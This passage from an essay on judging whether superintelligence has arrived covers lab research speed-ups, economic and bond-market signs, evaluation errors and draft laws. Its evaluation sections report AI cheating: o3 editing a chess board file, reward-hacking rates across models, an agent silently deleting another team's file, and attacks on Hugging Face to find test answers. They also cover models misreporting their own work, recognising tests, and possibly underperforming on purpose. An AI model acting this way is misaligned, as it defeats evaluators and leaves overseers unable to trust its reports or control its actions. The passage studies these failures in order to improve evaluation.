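A doubling is a striking result. Mowshowitz cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But a doubling is still far from the 2,000-fold speed-up that the *AI 2027* scenario associates with superintelligence. Mowshowitz replies that the doubling came several months ahead of that scenario's schedule, and that simple extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The range for the past year is 1.1 to 2.9, so the extrapolation for next year is little more than a guess.

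The two companies' results could both be right. Google DeepMind assessed itself and used a different index, and it may also get less help from its models than Anthropic does. If it does get less help, the automation of AI research depends on how a laboratory works as much as on how intelligent its machines are.

### More code without more software

Companies that use AI without developing it have a similar difficulty. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents greatly increased the code that developers produced but not the software that the firms shipped. People still had to review the code, and *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that review times rose by 49 per cent and requests for revisions nearly doubled. Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much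 code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, while METR estimates that the company's models improved only about twice as fast.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million conversations with Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists mostly spent this time on more research, but they also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted more help checking what AI produced. If a superintelligence could write a year's hypotheses in an afternoon, the backlog would grow, and the number of finished discoveries might hardly change until someone built more laboratories. The number of finished discoveries is therefore a poor measure of how intelligent the machine is, although relying on it reduces the risk of declaring superintelligence too early.

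### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked what the statistics would look like if computers were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he considered two ways this could happen, through what people buy and through how firms produce it.

Rapid progress in computing can accelerate growth indefinitely only if people keep moving their spending towards computing. As computing gets cheaper, the share of income people spend on it may rise or fall. Artificial light became thousands of times cheaper over two centuries, and although people used far more of it, they now spend so little on it that further improvements barely affect their living standards. If the share spent on computing shrinks in the same way, economic growth will come to depend on whatever is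 hardest to improve, such as nursing or housing.

On the production side, the outcome depends on whether machines can replace workers. A factory owner who buys a second machine but has nobody to operate it gains little. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the owner can use the output of the first machine to buy a second and the output of both to buy more, without running out of labour. According to Nordhaus, the data should then show productivity and wages growing faster and faster, firms owning more capital for each dollar of output, computers and software making up more of that capital, and a growing share of income going to the owners of capital instead of to workers.

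Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were both rising, but so slowly that he put the singularity about a century away or more. For example, if capital receives 40 per cent of income and its share rises by half a percentage point a year, it takes 80 years to reach 80 per cent.

His data come from before companies could buy AI agents, so his results are weak evidence about 2026. His list of signs is still useful because it separates a boom in computers from a change in what limits growth. The current construction of data centres fits one of the signs, since firms are putting more of their investment into computing. Firms did the same in the late 1990s, when American productivity growth sped up for about a decade before slowing again.

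### Interest rates and what investors expect

Growth figures describe the recent past, whereas interest rates depend partly on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to save for old age. Both would need a higher return to persuade them to save, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

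Economists write the relation, in its simplest form, as:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of death

Here γ describes how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If people come to expect growth of 10 per cent, the rate rises to 11 per cent. If they still expect growth of 2 per cent but come to see a 5 per cent risk each year that everyone will die, it rises to 8 per cent. Long-dated, inflation-protected American government bonds paid less than 2 per cent when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 years.

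In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple theory, investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to think that extreme outcomes, such as extinction and a world of plenty, were less likely. This is odd, because the technology was improving quickly. Perhaps some investors had expected more from the new models, or feared for their jobs and saved more.

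That last possibility weakens the argument. If most of the gains go to a few owners of machines, everyone else may save more because they expect to lose their income, which pushes rates down. Rates also rise when governments borrow more, or when technology companies borrow to build data centres that may never pay for themselves. Investors can also be wrong. A week before Alpöge's proof, forecasters were wrong by nine years about when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, and bond traders have no obvious advantage over them. A jump in long-term real rates with no other explanation would show that investors had changed their minds about AI, but not whether they were right to.

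### Jobs, growth and revenue

American employment figures for late 2026 are weak but not dramatic. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent, which is low by historical standards. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it, so the true number could be lower or higher. The bank also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs relative to the earlier trend, so AI may currently be creating construction jobs faster than it eliminates office jobs.

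The American economy grew by about 2 per cent in 2025, close to its average for this century, and output per hour has risen by roughly 2 per cent a year since the Second World War. Small changes in these figures are hard to interpret. If yearly productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points, a lasting acceleration of one point would take about nine years to exceed twice the margin of uncertainty. An acceleration of ten points would be obvious within a year. The statistics can therefore detect the growth people imagine a superintelligence would bring, but they are nearly useless for detecting the effect of a good new tool.

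AI companies' revenue responds faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. Todd attributes this apparent acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total, since OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. For example, if one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. As Todd recognises, the main question is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger company.

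OpenAI's recent revenue shows why extrapolating is risky. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Revenue depends on prices and competition as well as the models' capabilities, and $50 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of the American economy. A company could also keep a much better model for internal research and earn nothing from it.

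### Whether a quiet economy counts as evidence

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and much of the work in an economy is open-ended.

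History supports the claim that new technology takes time to raise productivity. American factory owners began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after they had replaced buildings designed around a central steam engine. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A hospital that bought a superintelligent diagnostician in November 2026 would still have to negotiate with insurers and retrain its staff, and it could not start a clinical trial and have the results by the end of the year. So the ordinary growth of 2026 is very weak evidence that superintelligence has not arrived.

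This excuse does not hold indefinitely. Unlike an electric motor, a superintelligence could plan a factory's new layout, write the training course and draft the application to the regulator. Its owner could also avoid slow customers by starting a rival firm. Some delays would remain, because concrete takes time to set and drug trials can take five years, but delays that come from people not knowing how to reorganise should shrink. If ten years pass without a noticeable change in growth, either the machine is less capable than its makers believe or somebody is deliberately holding it back. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is also less reassuring than it may sound to people who worry about AI, because a dangerous machine could exist for years before any economist saw a sign of it.

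Rapid growth would be hard to interpret for a different reason. If an economy suddenly grew by 15 per cent a year, machines might have learned to do everything by themselves, or people might have become extraordinarily productive with their help. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same ambiguity. AI may account for 80 per cent of the acceleration in the sense that most of it would disappear without AI, but it might also disappear without Anthropic's researchers. If the acceleration depends on both, nobody can say how much of it each produces. Someone with a human-plus-machine definition could therefore count the doubling as a step towards superintelligence, while someone with a machine-alone definition could accept every figure and not count it.

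A few of the signs do bear on that disagreement. If the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that need a person fell from 88 per cent to 5 while its index kept rising at least as fast, the machines would evidently be doing more of the work on their own. In the wider economy, Nordhaus's measure of capital's share of income is a better sign than growth, because employers keep paying people whose help they need. It could still mislead, since capital's share also rises when a few companies charge monopoly prices, and wages might stay high in professions that the law reserves for people.

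## How a verdict can go wrong

People who judge whether superintelligence has arrived can announce it too early (a false alarm) or fail to notice it (a missed arrival). A stricter pass mark makes false alarms rarer but missed arrivals more common, so a government preparing for dangerous machines might choose a lower mark than an investor deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company. But many errors come from how people run and read the tests, and evaluators can reduce those without making either mistake more common.

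### Leaked answers

Language models learn from a large part of the public internet. If somebody posts an exam there with its answers, a model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can work out 60 per cent of the questions on an exam, but 30 per cent of the questions were in its training data with their answers. It gets all of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 30 + 42 = 72 per cent, which is 12 points more than it would score on equally hard new questions.

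An evaluator can detect this by writing new questions of the same difficulty, on which the model would score only 60. To prevent it, the evaluator has to keep the questions secret. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, keeps the questions in its own benchmarks secret. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and an evaluator who runs a test on a company's servers may reveal the questions to that company. An open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis avoids these problems because nobody has an answer to leak.

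### Cheating

A model can also get hold of the answers during a test or interfere with the scoring. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 per cent of its attempts, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won fairly. An evaluator who looked only at the results would have credited o3 with beating one of the world's best chess programs.

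Researchers call this reward hacking. To measure it, Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

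| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody can use these rates to correct a model's score on another test, because the opportunities to cheat differ from task to task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found that more capable models were neither more nor less likely to cheat, and its researchers suspect that the way companies train models causes the cheating. We therefore can't expect cheating to disappear as models improve.

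Cheating can inflate scores a great deal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 hacking challenges. On average they passed 41.5 per cent of the time but only 26.1 per cent honestly, and some models' pass rates were as much as five times too high. The models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating, in one case in just 0.3 per cent of records. When the researchers forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. Since instructions are evidently not enough, an evaluator has to read the record of each success, as these researchers did for 1,518 attempts, and publish the score without the dishonest ones.

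Groups of agents need extra care because cheating spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. A third of the agents cheated when they had no teammate to copy and knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". If an evaluator compares a group of agents with a mixed team of agents and people, one early cheat could therefore raise the whole group's score. Deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would probably be safer than leaving it there with a warning.

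### Selected successes and long lists of signs

A company that publishes only its model's successes can cause a false alarm without cheating. OpenAI's choice of which proofs to release is one example. A company can also select from repeated attempts at a single task. A model with a 2 per cent chance of writing a good novel on each attempt has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of writing at least one in 100 independent attempts.

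Whether a company misleads readers by showing only a model's best attempt depends on who or what picked it. If a model makes 100 attempts at a proof, the proof checker Lean can pick out the valid one without human help. But if an editor reads 100 mostly bad novels to find the good one, the editor's taste helped produce the book, and anyone judging the machine alone should not give it full credit. The company should therefore say how many attempts there were and who or what chose among them.

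The more indicators of superintelligence an institute follows, the more likely it is to get a false positive, meaning that an indicator signals superintelligence when there is none. Suppose it follows 20 independent indicators, such as research speed, company revenue and bond yields, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that none of them gives one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If the institute takes fresh, independent readings every three months, the chance over a year rises to about 98 per cent.

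A commentator who notices the one positive indicator and forgets the other 19 will nearly always have something to announce. The institute should publish all 20 results every time and decide beforehand how many positives it needs. If it needs at least four at once, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1.6 per cent, assuming the indicators are independent. Real indicators seldom are. For example, an investment boom could raise AI companies' revenue, construction and interest rates together, and the institute would count one cause three times.

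### Accidents that look like genius

Musk cited AI systems that hacked into outside companies as a sign of the singularity, and Live Science wrote that Anthropic's Claude "broke out" of a closed test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to real companies' systems in four incidents, all during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the open internet. Claude needed some skill to get into the companies' systems, but it didn't have to break out of the test first. OpenAI's models did break out of their test environment in July, but InternetUA reports that they attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, so part of the evidence Musk cited was an attempt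 to cheat.

An evaluator can guard against this kind of mistake by testing an older model in the same faulty set-up. If the older model also gets through, the incident is a sign of bad security rather than a new ability. Anthropic's records contain something close to this comparison, because one of the four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, about six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

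In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both models broke into a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. A set-up mistake gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, but the result is still much better evidence of skill than one from a test that somebody accidentally connected to the internet.

### Tests that underrate a machine

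Missed arrivals often result from tests that do not show what a machine can do. A bad set-up can hide what the machine does alone, just as a badly organised team can hide what people add to it. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, still strongly affects what AI systems can achieve. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, such software raised one model's score from 13 to 95 per cent.

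Too little computing power has the same effect. Suppose a model scores 40 when an evaluator spends $10 on each task, 55 at $100 and 70 at $1,000. The score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in spending and shows no sign of levelling off, so 70 is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If the scores were 40, 68 and 70, more money would probably make little difference. An evaluator should keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, or publish the score at every budget tested.

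The budget matters especially for demanding definitions. If 30,000 experts earn $200,000 a year each, ten years of their work costs $60 billion. A machine that doesn't match their work with $1,000 of computing has not failed the DeepMind standard, because nobody has given it comparable resources.

Outside evaluators may also test the wrong model. Companies keep some of their strongest models for internal use, and even a public release doesn't guarantee an outside test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The public may also use a weaker version than the one the institute tests. For its hacking tests, the institute switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, so a customer trying the same thing would get a worse result. A careful verdict should therefore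 name the model, its date and its settings. Evaluators can support the claim that no model released by 1 December passed, but not the claim that superintelligence does not exist, because that also covers machines they have never seen.

### Machines that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

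A model that knows it is being tested may still behave as it would outside the test, so the 96 per cent does not by itself make the results wrong. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency evaluation invariance and distinguishes it from awareness. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits, it found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

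Two experiments from November suggest that the effect varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial scenario designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from one scenario. If it holds more widely, a low cheating rate in a test may be partly due to the model recognising the test, and Gray Swan's figures could be too low for some models.

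Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

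Both experiments concern models' behavior, not their ability, but wrong guesses about a test's purpose could also lower scores on tests of ability. A model that mistakes a hard engineering task for a test of caution might stop and ask for permission, and the evaluator would record that it could not do the engineering. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator can state the test's purpose plainly and compare the results with similar work the model has done for real users.

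A machine that recognised a test could also do badly on purpose, perhaps because a high score would lead people to restrict it. The score alone wouldn't distinguish this from a lack of ability. An evaluator might notice that the machine failed easy questions while answering harder ones of the same kind, or that it did much better when nothing seemed to depend on the result, but a clever enough machine could avoid leaving these signs. A failure is therefore weaker evidence about a machine's ability than a success achieved without cheating, because the machine may be hiding what it can do.

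### Moving goalposts

People can also miss the arrival of superintelligence by changing the standard each time a machine meets it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, recalls that since Turing's time prominent computer scientists have declared that machines would never do certain things, such as invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, which machines later did. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, has become "a bit of a moving benchmark", because what it takes to convince people changes.

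Some of these changes are reasonable. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play grandmaster chess. Deep Blue did it without general intelligence, so they were right to stop treating chess as a sign of it. Seth similarly thinks the Turing test measures "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", which would be a fault in the test even if no machine had passed it.

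Critics can check their own fairness by asking what they would have concluded if the machine had failed. Suppose someone is 20 per cent confident that a machine is superintelligent and would drop to 10 per cent if it failed a test that it has an even chance of passing. That person must go up to 30 per cent if it passes, because the two possible results have to average out at 20. A critic who would have counted failure against the machine can't say that passing means nothing. Writing both numbers down before the test makes it easier to be consistent.

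### Gradual arrival and Seth's exponential

There may be no single day on which superintelligence arrives. If machines beat the experts in 30 per cent of task families one year, 60 per cent the next, then 85 and then 96, they pass a 95 per cent standard in the fourth year, but that year's improvement is the smallest of the three. People who compare each model only with the previous one may never see a change big enough to announce. Slow institutions can also keep the change out of the economic statistics. The remedy is to compare every new model with the same fixed group of people and publish the share of task families in which it beats them, so that readers who prefer a different threshold can see when it was passed.

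Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He argues that an exponential curve looks "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you" wherever you stand on it. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Level | Rise over the past three years | Rise over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 56 |
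| 6 | 64 | 56 | 448 |
| 9 | 512 | 448 | 3,584 |

In every row, the next rise is eight times the previous one. An observer in year 3 has as much reason to feel at a turning point as an observer in year 9, so the feeling is not evidence that either is at one. Seth's argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from the speed of recent progress that this must be the decisive moment.

We may be able to recognise superintelligence when it arrives. An exponential curve has no special point of its own, but a comparison with people supplies one. If the best experts are at 100, the curve in the table passes them between years 6 and 7, and an observer who measures it can say so at the time. An observer can also detect a change in the rate of growth. On a chart where each step up the axis multiplies the level by ten, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and faster growth bends it upwards.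 Measurements contain errors, so an observer may need several to be sure, but that could mean a delay of months instead of decades. Seth's conclusion that recognition comes only in hindsight is more convincing for the singularity, which people define by a course of events that has to unfold before anyone can describe it.

### Judging a machine that is abler than its judges

A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the person or machine being judged. A slow runner can time a race, and a beginner who knows the rules of chess can tell which of two grandmasters is better by counting their wins, even without understanding their moves.

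It also helps that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 might have to try 24 primes. Once a machine has answered 89 and 97, a person can check the answer with one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find, which is why volunteers could check the Riemann proof within a day although no mathematician had found one in 160 years.

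Checking is much harder when there is no quick test of success. If a machine recommends a pension policy, people may have to wait 40 years for the result, and even then they won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. It is also easier to confirm that something has a flaw than that it has none. A programmer can confirm a reported bug by triggering it, but may have to examine the whole program to be confident that no bugs remain.

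A machine's description of its own work can mislead a judge who does not look at the work. Fable 5.2 misreported some of the numbers in its own code, but its account of its attempts was so plausible that when peralice first read them, the cheating alerts looked like mistakes by the automatic grader. The judge could still catch this, because comparing a number in a summary with a number in a program takes much less skill than writing the program.

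When nobody knows the right answer, judges can look for answers that contradict each other. Suppose a machine gives a bridge a 30 per cent chance of collapsing by 2040 and a 20 per cent chance of collapsing by 2050. A judge can see without knowing any engineering that at least one figure must be wrong, because a bridge that has collapsed by 2040 has also collapsed by 2050. Sometimes judges can also work out the minimum size of the error. If a machine gives two rival candidates a 70 and a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, the figures add up to 130, so together they are at least 30 points too high.

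These consistency checks can expose errors but can't show that an answer is right. A clock that is always an hour slow is consistent, and a deceptive machine could also give consistent answers. A contradiction doesn't show that the machine is worse than people either, because experts contradict themselves too. An evaluator should therefore give the experts the same paired questions and compare how often each side contradicts itself.

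### Rice's theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no general procedure can decide whether a machine displays superintelligence, so "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They also argue that no general procedure can decide whether a program will harm people.

They base this on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

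The theorem follows from Turing's proof that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector of superintelligence and one superintelligent program, S. To find out whether any other program, P, ever stops, they could write a new program with two steps:

1. Run P and ignore its result.
2. When P has stopped, behave exactly like S.

If P stops, the new program goes on to behave like S, so it is superintelligent. If P runs forever, the new program never answers anything, so it is not superintelligent. The detector would therefore reveal, for every P, whether P stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect detector.

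The proof is correct, but it rules out less than Alfonseca and colleagues suggest. As Fox points out, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from judging a particular program. No single method can tell for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" once will stop. Evaluators have to judge a few dozen models, not every program that could exist.

Fox also argues that Rice's theorem applies only to properties that two programs must share if they always give the same outputs, and speed isn't one of them. Two programs could give identical answers, one in a second and the other in a million years. The DeepMind definition requires a superintelligence to be about ten times as fast as the experts, so the slow program would fail it and the fast one might pass. The theorem doesn't rule out a procedure for deciding such a property, though it doesn't guarantee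 one. A time limit also removes the problem of programs that never stop. If an evaluator sets 1,000 problems and allows an hour for each, the test will end within 1,000 hours whatever the machine does.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people trust ordinary software without proof that it is safe. For example, people open phone apps all day, though nobody has proved that doing so won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same trust would be justified for a superintelligence that keeps learning. This is a reasonable worry about safety, because one disastrous action among millions could be enough to make a machine unsafe. But a machine can be superintelligent without succeeding every time, so a large sample of its work is enough to judge whether it is superintelligent.

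Suppose an evaluator draws 300 tasks at random from a large agreed collection, and the machine beats the experts on 290 of them. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, it would beat them on between 94 and 98 per cent of the whole collection. This calculation requires no knowledge of how the machine works, but it assumes the machine has not cheated or seen the answers.

Different kinds of test can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose someone is 1 per cent confident that a machine is superintelligent. The machine then passes a secret exam, solves a landmark problem and does outstandingly well in real work, and a superintelligence would be five times as likely as a lesser machine to pass each test. If the tests are independent, a superintelligence would be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely to pass all three, and confidence rises to 56 per cent. If the machine passed all three because of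 the same leaked answers, they should count as one test at most, and confidence should be no higher than about 5 per cent.

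## Writing the definition into forecasts, laws and contracts

A person can be 56 per cent confident that a machine is superintelligent, but a bookmaker has to pay one side of a bet, and a regulator has to decide whether to close a laboratory. So forecasters write a resolution criterion, a rule that fixes in advance what will settle a question and who will judge it. Laws and contracts that mention superintelligence also need a resolution criterion, but most of those drafted so far leave out part of it.

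### The president's order

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September, requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier and then polled his followers on social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

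According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines super intelligence as whatever an existing statute counts as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The statute sets no level of performance and doesn't require the system to outperform anyone, so a spam filter counts as super intelligence. The definition arguably excludes a machine that chose its own objectives, which is the kind that worries people most.

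The order's stated reason for the new name is that today's systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". That claim is about augmentation and would also be true of many tools that nobody calls superintelligent.

The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing laws (including those that define AI), regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until Congress or an agency changes them. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley Rein expects his proposal to build on a September speech in which he argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. If so, he has little reason to include a threshold, since its main use would be to impose duties on the systems above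 it.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

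Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Suppose a university's federal grant requires it to report all work on "super intelligence", and a private donor forbids work on "superintelligence". Although the two terms look the same except for a space, a program that spots diseased wheat in photographs falls under the grant's rule and not the donor's.

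### Two bills with a threshold

A year to the day before Trump's order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or "can easily be modified" to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
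- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control, at great risk to humanity.

The condition on performance is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, because a machine only has to match humans. It also doesn't specify which humans. If the comparison is with a typical person, a machine could meet the condition years before it outdid any specialist. The condition about escaping control, by contrast, is too strict. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not count if its owner had made it reliably unable to change itself, so better safety work would make a machine less likely to be legally superintelligent. The phrase "can easily be modified" reduces this problem, since an owner could not avoid the label just by switching self-modification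 off.

This definition has almost no effect on companies' costs, because the duties fall on anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Otherwise they could not release the system, and a violation would cost them at least $1 million a day. The definition matters mainly for the programme's advice to Congress. Its staff would help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent, and would draft options, including nationalisation, in case that seemed likely.

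Separating the duty from the definition is sensible, because a company can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a way for the government to keep track of a fast-changing field. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the duty would not apply. The Energy Secretary could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it.

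Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes undermining the US government. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

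With penalties like these, small differences in wording matter a great deal. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders's office described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". That phrase would allow a machine exactly as good as people, which the summary would ban. "A broad range" is also weaker than "most", and could plausibly cover chatbots that are already on sale. The full text had not been released on the day of the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the drafters may have settled some of this since.

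A legislator who wants to prevent superintelligence should prohibit AI that comes before it. If the law took effect only once a machine was far beyond every expert, somebody would have to build the machine before a court could find it illegal. But it would be clearer to call the prohibited AI by another name, such as "restricted AI", and to define it by abilities that an inspector can test. For example, an inspector could test whether a machine can break into a well-defended copy of a government network, since nobody can safely test whether it can overthrow a government.

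### A petition and a forecast

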